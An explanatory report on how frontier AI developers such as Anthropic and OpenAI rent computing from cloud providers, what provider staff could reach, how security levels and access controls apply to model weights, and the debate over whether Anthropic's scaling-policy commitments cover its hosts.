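# Cloud providers and the security and oversight of frontier AI models

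## Who owns the computers that frontier AI runs on?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini. Training one takes a huge number of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes many more. The chips are housed in data centres, industrial buildings with their own power and cooling. Some developers (the companies that train the models) own their data centres. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, rent most of their computing power from cloud providers, companies that rent out machines in data centres they own or lease. The provider often also owns shares in the developer or sells competing AI models.

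Training produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission or the safeguards the developer has built around it. A developer that rents its machines therefore keeps its most sensitive file on another company's equipment.

A workload is a computing job that a customer runs on rented machines, such as a training run. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers, as happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. The management layer is the provider's software for starting, stopping, isolating and configuring customers' machines. Every rented machine depends on this software, though customers see little of it.

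*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides large suppliers of computing power into government-funded supercomputing centres, private clusters and public clouds. A company with a private cluster can use it for its own models or rent it to another firm. A public cloud is open to any paying customer. Meta trained its first two Llama models on private clusters, but in 2024 much of the frontier work ran on the public clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

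### One model from training to sale

The infrastructure behind a single AI model can have several owners, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows. OpenAI trained the model in Abilene, Texas, at the main site of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*, the site runs on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and uses NVIDIA's GB200 systems. The site's management layer is therefore Oracle's.

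It is less clear who owns the building. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists six partners and developers for the site (OpenAI, Oracle, Lancium, Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure) but does not show which of them own the land, the buildings and the chips. Oracle appears to carry much of the upfront cost. According to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), Oracle announced in November 2026 that it had secured the money, partly from its own suppliers, to deliver the infrastructure OpenAI has ordered.

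Encryption scrambles a stored file, and a key unscrambles it. Large cloud providers generally let customers have the provider create and hold the key, control the key themselves inside a key service that the provider runs, or keep it on hardware elsewhere. Companies rarely publish which arrangement they use for model weights. Under any of them, the key protects the weights only in storage, because ordinary chips need the weights unscrambled to compute with them.

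The next stage, testing, has the least public information. A developer tests a model by running it on questions and tasks, which requires a full copy of the weights on some machine. That machine doesn't have to be one that trained the model. In its 2026 announcements of computing deals, Anthropic mentions training Claude and running it for customers, but never names a separate location for testing.

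OpenAI uses a different host to sell the finished model. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI may now also serve customers from any other provider's cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property in models and products until 2032, which gives it rights in the models that an ordinary cloud provider would not have. A model like GPT-5.5 can therefore move from machines under Oracle's management layer to machines under Microsoft's, and later to other providers' machines.

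### Bare machines, managed machines and model platforms

How much of the stack a provider operates depends on what it rents out. A customer that rents bare machines gets whole physical servers and installs its own operating system and all the software that runs on it. The provider still runs the building, the power and the network, and it keeps the controls that restart a server or wipe it for the next customer.

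With managed machines, the provider does more of the work. Its software divides physical servers into virtual ones, attaches storage, schedules jobs and replaces hardware that fails. The customer gives up some control and needs fewer engineers.

The third arrangement is a model platform, through which the provider sells access to a finished model. Amazon's is Bedrock, Google's is Vertex AI and Microsoft's is Foundry. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock sends its questions to an Amazon service and pays Amazon. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock, and that Claude was then the only frontier model on all three platforms. It also promised a variant, the Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), which would offer Anthropic's own full product through a customer's existing Amazon account and bill.

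One developer can use all of these at once, and some add their own software on top. Anthropic has built what it calls an orchestration layer, which assigns workloads to chips across its providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a way to hold down costs and depend less on any one supplier. The orchestration layer sits above the providers' management layers and does not replace them.

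### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic's arrangements are the most fully documented, because it filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Amazon is its primary training and cloud provider. By April Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and had agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. (Data-centre capacity is usually given as electrical power, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, from May, lists a further 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip company Broadcom, beginning in 2027, as well as $30 billion of capacity on Azure and a $50 billion building programme with the specialist provider Fluidstack.

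Much of this spending is binding. According to the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google, even if it leaves the capacity idle. All three have invested in Anthropic, compete with it and buy its models. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and "gain insight" into its business. The three companies' shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as primarily strategic business partners. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports ownership caps of 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google.

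SpaceX, which now contains Elon Musk's AI business, is a more surprising host. In May 2026 Anthropic took over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips. Musk said he was comfortable leasing it because his own AI division had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. But SpaceX's prospectus, reproduced in Willison (2026), states that Grok 5 is being trained at Colossus 2 and that Anthropic has capacity at both sites, so Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with a rival developer that owns the site. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side may give 90 days' notice to end the arrangement, starting from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

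Anthropic's plan for more independence, Anthropic Direct, should reduce its reliance on competitors. The company describes it as a move towards data centres of its own, but it will lease the computing capacity from outside partners for about $125 billion over five years. The partners will secure the land, power and buildings, and their employees will run the sites from day to day. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

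OpenAI has similarly spread its business across several providers. Besides Microsoft, a major shareholder, and Oracle, it had agreements with Amazon's and Google's clouds even before its Microsoft contract changed in April (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which belongs to SoftBank, its partner in Stargate (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November TensorWave, a specialist cloud provider, agreed to supply it with 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity over six years (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

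Google, Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, own the computers they use for AI. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres on chips it designed, and rents the same kind of chip to Anthropic. Meta has long built its own data centres. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a network of them, including Prometheus and Hyperion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025).

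| Developer | Main hosts | Owns its machines? | Hosts' other ties to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, specialist clouds | Very few; leases planned through Anthropic Direct | Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors, competitors and customers; SpaceX is a competitor |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, TensorWave | Mostly rents or leases | Microsoft is a major shareholder and licensee; Google is a competitor |
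| Google | Itself | Yes | None; it also hosts Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Meta | Mainly itself | Mostly | None |
| SpaceX | Itself | Yes | None; it also hosts Anthropic |

Public information about who hosts frontier AI is incomplete. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts in 2023 and 2024, three of them from large cloud companies. None could or would say how many chips any location held, because providers treat the figures as highly confidential. Stock-market filings have since made some information public. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted eighteen relationships, of which only four appear by name on both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai without naming it in the prospectus. Another specialist provider, CoreWeave, has disclosed its tie to Anthropic only in press releases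 and an investor presentation. An outsider therefore cannot list all the companies whose machines might hold Claude's weights. Many of the largest figures also describe capacity that is not yet running, so fewer companies are hosts today than the contracts suggest.

### Shared responsibility

Cloud contracts deal with this split ownership through a principle the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, hardware, network and management layer. The customer secures what it runs there, including its software, data and passwords, and decides which employees may open which files. Amazon calls its own half security "of" the cloud and the customer's half security "in" the cloud. Under this division, the provider is responsible if a burglar carries a disk out of the building, while the developer is responsible if one of its engineers leaves a password in a public code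 repository and a thief uses it to download the weights.

The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the type of service. A developer on bare machines has to maintain everything from the operating system upwards. On managed machines the provider takes over part of that work, and on a model platform it also runs the service that receives customers' questions and returns the answers. But the contract only settles who must prevent or repair a given fault. Engineering and the provider's internal rules determine what its staff and software can reach, and that access can extend well into the part of the system the customer is responsible for.

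This division helps to explain why cloud providers get so little attention in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and protect the weights. A framework describes one company's own conduct. The developer can commit to background checks on its employees or limits on who may copy the weights, but it does not control the provider's technicians or management software. For those, it relies on its contract and on the security certificates and auditors' reports that the provider supplies to customers generally. The provider has promised secure infrastructure to every customer and does not have to report separately on how it protects a model whose theft could endanger the public. A framework that described each host's security would also be hard to keep current. Anthropic reached agreements with SpaceX several times between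 May and October 2026, and would have had to revise such a framework each time.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues that providers should have legal obligations in AI development beyond their commercial contracts. Providers would secure AI systems and infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules against those who break them. Under shared responsibility, providers already have a duty to paying customers to secure the infrastructure. The proposal would make that a duty to the public as well.

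## What can a cloud provider's staff reach, and what limits them?

A cloud provider's employees work every day on the systems that customers' models depend on. Technicians replace failed disks, administrators update the management layer, support engineers trace faults, and another team runs the system that checks passwords. What an employee could take depends on their job and on whether the model is in storage or running. Governments can also order the provider to hand over data.

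### What each kind of access could expose

Technicians can open machines and carry parts out of the building. A stolen disk is of little use if the customer encrypted the files on it and keeps the key elsewhere. A running server is more exposed because its memory holds the weights in readable form, along with any training data or test questions in use. Reading them from memory takes skill and equipment. Large models also run across many chips, so one server may hold only part of the weights. A technician also may not know whose job a server is running.

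The size of the weights also gives some protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation, and that copying one out unnoticed is hard. Size is less of an obstacle for staff whose job includes removing disks from the building.

Administrators of the management layer can affect thousands of machines remotely. On a conventional cloud server, the software that divides the machine between customers can read each customer's memory. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) therefore counts rogue administrators, who could extract users' prompts and model weights, among the threats to hosted models. Administrators can also read training data and test results while a machine is processing them. They cannot read files that the customer encrypted elsewhere and never decrypts on the provider's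 machines.

Renting bare machines reduces this exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because the provider still runs the small controllers that restart and reset each server. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, recommends that data centres treat the management network as "Tier-0", the class security teams reserve for systems that control all the others.

Support engineers usually see less. A fault report might contain error messages, settings and performance logs. These would show when a training run started and where it failed, but they wouldn't include the weights. Sometimes the report also includes a copy of the machine's memory from when it crashed, which could contain fragments of anything the machine was using, including the weights. An engineer who can run commands on the machine can reach roughly what an administrator can until the session ends. Customers often want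 to grant this access quickly, because a stalled training run leaves expensive chips idle.

Controlling accounts and keys is a less noticeable way to gain access. The sign-in system determines whom the cloud treats as the customer, so anyone who controls it could pose as one of the developer's engineers and open whatever that engineer may open, including stored weights, datasets, test results and logs. Encrypting stored files doesn't prevent this if the engineer's account also has permission to decrypt them. If the developer requires separate approval for each use of the key, an impostor without that approval gets only encrypted files.

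A government order relies on the same access. According to *Guarding Your Conversations* (2025), authorities in some countries can compel cloud operators to surrender users' data without the users' knowledge. The paper is about chatbot users, but a developer's stored files are also customer data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must comply with a valid warrant even when the data is stored abroad. An order cannot make a provider reveal data it has no means of reading. But it overrides company rules, so staff who would otherwise lose their jobs for opening a customer's file must help open it.

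### The limits that providers publish

One common limit is approval by a second person. An engineer states a reason for needing access, a colleague agrees, and the system opens a session that expires after a set time. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval also let customers accept or refuse certain requests from the provider's staff. Requiring approval makes it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone. But it works only if the approver understands what the engineer is about to do, and it usually doesn't cover emergencies or legal demands.

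Providers also sell access logs, such as Google's Access Transparency, which show a customer when and why the provider's staff accessed its content. These logs can reveal misuse that the customer would otherwise never learn of, but they don't prevent it. The provider also writes the logs itself, so an employee who can bypass or change the logging system may leave no entry.

Customer-held keys protect stored weights better. If the key is on the developer's own hardware, the provider cannot decrypt the stored weights, even if an employee wants to see them or a court orders it. This protection ends once the developer decrypts the weights to use them. Keeping data encrypted during use requires confidential computing, which has its own limits.

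Amazon goes further and claims that its operators have no way to access customer data. Its Nitro System, which AWS launched in 2017, uses dedicated hardware and a very small piece of software to handle storage, networking and dividing a server into virtual machines. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro server, read a customer's memory or open data on encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a server must use a fixed set of administrative commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none of these commands returns customer data. AWS says these limits apply even to its most privileged operators. The claim matters for frontier AI because Amazon is Anthropic's primary training provider.

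NCC Group, a British security consultancy, reviewed Nitro in the last quarter of 2022 at Amazon's request. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes this as an architecture review focused on particular claims about the administrative commands. NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design". AWS lists the statements NCC Group confirmed, including that employees have no way to log in and that no administrative command can reach customer content.

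A design review tests whether the system would keep operators out if Amazon built and ran it as described. It gives much less assurance about the servers running today, nearly four years later, or about future updates, which Amazon writes and installs. AWS has since worked on proving mathematically that Nitro's isolation software keeps customers apart, which would give more assurance about that component. The promise covers Amazon's rented servers and their storage, but it doesn't protect against someone who signs in with a developer's stolen credentials.

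### RAND's five security levels

How strong these limits need to be depends on the attacker. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop, and suggests measures for each. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights.

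| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some measures that concern the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Use of a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guards, logged visits, review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Searches for unauthorised devices, suppliers as secure as the developer |
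| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, logging of all physical access |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, a fully isolated network |

At the lowest levels of RAND's security scale, renting from a cloud provider protects a small company by giving it guards and modern security products. At higher levels, the company must also defend against the provider. The scale first includes insiders at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND's usual example of an insider is a company employee, and it lists "vendors with access to information" separately, under supply-chain attacks. Developers' own policies may or may not count a provider's technician as an insider.

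RAND's experts agreed on most of the measures for SL1 and SL2 but much less on those for the higher levels. Some insisted that weights are unsafe unless the developer cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical. That number is hard to reach on rented machines because the provider's staff add to the count, unless a design like Nitro really does exclude them.

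The levels are also a poor guide to the risk of government compulsion, because RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal the weights in secret. RAND warned that companies in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically would have a much harder time than its analysis implies.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, published a first draft standard for achieving it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires the weights to be kept in enclaves on a network with no outside connection. It also limits how fast data can leave, so that a thief who got past every other barrier still could not move the weights out. At least two authorised people must be present in the protected area at all times. Vendors may enter only with a continuous escort who holds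 the highest clearance, and the site must log everything the vendors do.

Rules like these would change the daily work of a cloud data centre, where the provider's technicians normally come and go on their own authority. Contributors to the draft include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the security chief of Fluidstack, one of Anthropic's providers, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without extra effort, AI systems will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

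Work on the middle of the scale is at an earlier stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that at least one developer has promised measures based on RAND's recommendations. A July 2026 workshop agenda from the US standards agency, NIST (2026), includes a RAND talk on an "SL3 Standard". NIST also published its own draft on the subject that month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft analyses threats and gaps in AI data centres and proposes basic solutions, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research know-how. It proposes five parallel levels for protecting methods and designs, which an employee can give away in a short conversation.

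### The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into mailboxes on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The breach affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew (2024). The group forged authentication tokens, which show a service that a user has already signed in, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed suspicious email activity on 15 June (ISACA, *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*).

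The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, investigated the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", according to the executive summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). The Board blamed a cascade of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate for a company so central to other organisations' computing.

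Many organisations lost control of their mailboxes at once because of a failure in Microsoft's sign-in system, which their own security teams did not run. The same kind of failure in a system guarding an AI developer's stored weights could be just as damaging. But the intruders were outsiders who read email, so the case is not evidence that Microsoft's staff abused their access or that anyone took a model.

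### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because the department restricts who may handle its sensitive data, Microsoft had US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervise the work. The engineers worked out what to do, and the escorts entered the commands.

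Many escorts lacked the skill to judge those commands. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a script had a harmless name but did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea". Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement, but the security plan it gave the department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

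Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon sent the company a letter of concern and began investigating whether any of the engineers had harmed national security. New rules in September banned cloud vendors from using China-based staff on Pentagon systems and required a record of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

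The Microsoft arrangement that ProPublica reported is the clearest public example of a required second-person check that did little in practice. It lasted nearly a decade, even though the customer has far more power to inspect its suppliers than an AI developer does. ProPublica described how espionage could have happened, but did not report that any engineer had stolen or damaged data. The systems held military information, and the reporting gives no reason to think that Microsoft used the same arrangement for AI developers.

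### The theft of Google's data-centre secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. About three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, he began taking confidential files. Prosecutors said the files included chip designs and described the hardware and software platform that let Google's data centres train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at thousands of pages.

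A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). He upheld the trade-secret counts, and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

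The case shows that an employee of a major provider could take a great deal of sensitive AI material, even without being especially careful. But the material was Google's own. Ding took documents he could access through his job, and the charges did not involve customer data or model weights. A limit such as Nitro would not have stopped him, because it protects what customers put on the servers, not the plans for building them.

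### Has a provider's employee ever taken a customer's weights?

There appears to be no public case of a cloud provider's staff doing this. The closest recent incident involved outsiders. Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second, criminals attacked another cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and through it reached those machines and more customer data. The exposed data included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Those customers had to rely on Fireworks' host as well as Fireworks, though they had no contract with the host and may not have known about it.

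The lack of a known case involving staff is only weak reassurance. If a provider's administrator copied a model from below the level of the developer's own software, the developer might never notice, and neither company would be eager to announce the theft. Many of RAND's national-security interviewees said that most of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. However, probably few people could carry out such a theft. They would need the right access, a way to find the correct machines among many thousands, and a way to transfer several terabytes or take hardware without anyone noticing.

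## Do AI developers' security commitments cover their cloud providers?

Developers' security commitments usually name kinds of attacker, such as criminals, spies and insiders. A cloud provider's staff don't clearly belong to any of these groups. The best-documented argument about how to classify them concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking the policy by keeping Claude's weights in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

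Under version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, Anthropic had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for its most capable models, which meant being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy's list of attackers included politically motivated hackers, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, along with roughly ten other groups that have a state's resources and can devise new kinds of attack.

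Anthropic treated insiders separately. It promised robust controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from an insider without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". It made no promise about "sophisticated insider risk", from an insider who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. Anthropic didn't make clear in the policy whether an insider had to work for the company.

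### Habryka's argument

Customers could use Claude in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too, so Habryka inferred that many ordinary data centres held copies of the weights. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras there, or records of physical access that the provider couldn't alter. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered a theft, the company's own espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude, and Habryka believed a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for its cloud providers' teams, so he concluded that it was probably violating its own commitment.

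Habryka rejected in advance one defence Anthropic could have made, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong among the ten or so groups with a state's resources. He argued that an attacker who controls the data centre doesn't need a new kind of attack, and that the list would be much longer than ten if companies like these counted.

Habryka objected that Anthropic's actions did not match its written commitments. He did not call the company reckless, and he wasn't sure that better security there would be good for the world.

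### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that ASL-3 protections extended to every environment where Anthropic deployed its models, including the cloud, and that the company had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that a May 2025 policy change excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

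Clinton's two answers can both be true, but they give different kinds of reassurance. If the standard was never meant to prevent theft by the host, Anthropic could apply all of it at every host and still be vulnerable to such theft.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said outright that the policy didn't cover Habryka's scenario. He read "insider" broadly, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA does, to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. He argued that such people are hard to defend against, and that a company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. At Claude's level of ability, his concern was that an individual or a small terrorist group would get hold of the model, and he didn't think theft by a company hosting the model added much to that risk. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

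Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders, and that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to *systems that process* the weights, which many more people have.

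Karnofsky conceded the point about the wording. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and after asking around he still didn't know why the policy put it differently. Among the attackers that Anthropic *had* promised to stop, he counted partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic kept that promise, but he said the judgement wasn't his to make and he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

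Karnofsky and Habryka now agreed that Anthropic had promised protection against a provider's ordinary technicians, but disagreed about whether it had delivered. Habryka still thought it unlikely that Anthropic had kept that promise. He estimated that hundreds of people outside Anthropic had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, though the number might be only tens, depending on whom Anthropic regarded as authorised.

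### Who counts as an insider?

The exchange produced three readings of version 2.2, and they give different answers about the people who matter most.

| Would Anthropic have promised protection against this person? | If insiders are only Anthropic's own staff | If insiders are anyone with access to the machines | If insiders are anyone authorised to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | No | No | No |
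| A provider's technician helping the provider's espionage team | Yes | No | Yes |
| A provider's executive who orders the theft | Yes | Probably not | Yes, unless the executive is authorised |
| An espionage team at a company that doesn't host Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the policy's text supports Habryka's reading, in which insiders are Anthropic's own staff. The list of attackers mentions "internal employees". Under another passage, quoted in the discussion, Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the standard even in "a third-party partner's environment", which treats the partner as an outside organisation with its own safeguards. Habryka's reading also fits one of Anthropic's reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders in May 2025. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), only a "relatively small number of employees" might be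 capable of stealing a model. That reasoning is hard to apply to the workforces of three of the world's largest companies.

The best support for a broader reading is the definition of a sophisticated insider, which depends on access and doesn't mention an employer. A provider's administrator has that kind of access. RAND's use of the term also allows the broader reading, since it gives company employees only as an example. On balance, Habryka had the better reading of the document, but a policy meant to let outsiders hold a company to its word should have been clear on this point.

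### Would a host steal a model, and could it?

Habryka himself thought an attempt was unlikely. He gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the following year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a serious fraud by a large company for what he saw as a smaller gain. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. Another critic argued that the theft would be a felony that could send executives to prison.

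The companies have financial reasons not to steal from Anthropic, which supports the critics. All three own shares in Anthropic and hold large contracts with it, and a provider caught stealing from one customer would frighten the rest. The year that Habryka's estimate covered has ended without a public case, but both sides would have considered that outcome likely, and a successful theft might have stayed secret. What Anthropic promised doesn't depend on the odds of theft, because its policy named kinds of attacker and didn't limit the promise to those likely to try.

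There is little evidence on whether a theft would succeed technically. One commenter argued that standing next to a machine is different from having access to it, and cited Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed to keep Amazon's own operators out. Habryka answered that security researchers have a long record of breaking into machines they can physically handle. Nitro is strong evidence that a lone administrator using ordinary tools would fail, but weaker evidence that a theft ordered by Amazon's leadership would, because Amazon builds the hardware and writes the software updates. NCC Group's review of the design didn't test whether people could tamper with the machines.

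Another commenter complained that Habryka had not shown which of the providers' existing controls would fail. The complaint was fair, because he had argued from the general difficulty of protecting hardware from its owner. But readers also had to take Anthropic's side on trust, because Clinton couldn't describe the company's arrangements with any host. Neither side cited a test on machines that run Claude.

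### The policy after the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, three months after the dispute. It separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations by itself. Under the earlier versions, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the world could be less safe.

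The rewrite removed the list of attackers from the policy. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to describe them in a Risk Report every three to six months. It must either keep its practice in line with those descriptions or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. This is looser than the old obligation. Anthropic could weaken a control at a host and still comply by reporting the change afterwards, provided its measures as a whole remained at least as robust.

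Its four revisions between April and July 2026 did not address Habryka's question, and none of them defines an insider or names a cloud host. Version 3.1 clarified when AI counts as having dramatically accelerated AI research. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, the July revision, changed the AI research threshold again and restricted the unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them.

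A few provisions of Anthropic's policy could still apply to cloud providers. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also affect cloud providers that compete with their customers. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, the second-highest of RAND's levels. But companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer could follow the recommendation without defending its weights against them.

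Anthropic has also stopped listing the controls it would require for more capable models, because it found such lists too rigid. It now prefers to set out what a developer must be able to argue about the risk, and which attackers the argument must address. This could suit cloud hosting, where the right controls differ between providers. But outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a developer has broken its commitments, because they have to judge an argument instead of checking a list.

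### What the Risk Reports say about weight security

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the new reports, was published in February. It said the company aimed to protect ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including corporate espionage, and against unsophisticated insiders. It still excluded sophisticated insiders and states able to use chains of previously unknown software flaws. A footnote repeated the disputed definition almost word for word, three months after Karnofsky said he didn't know why the policy used it.
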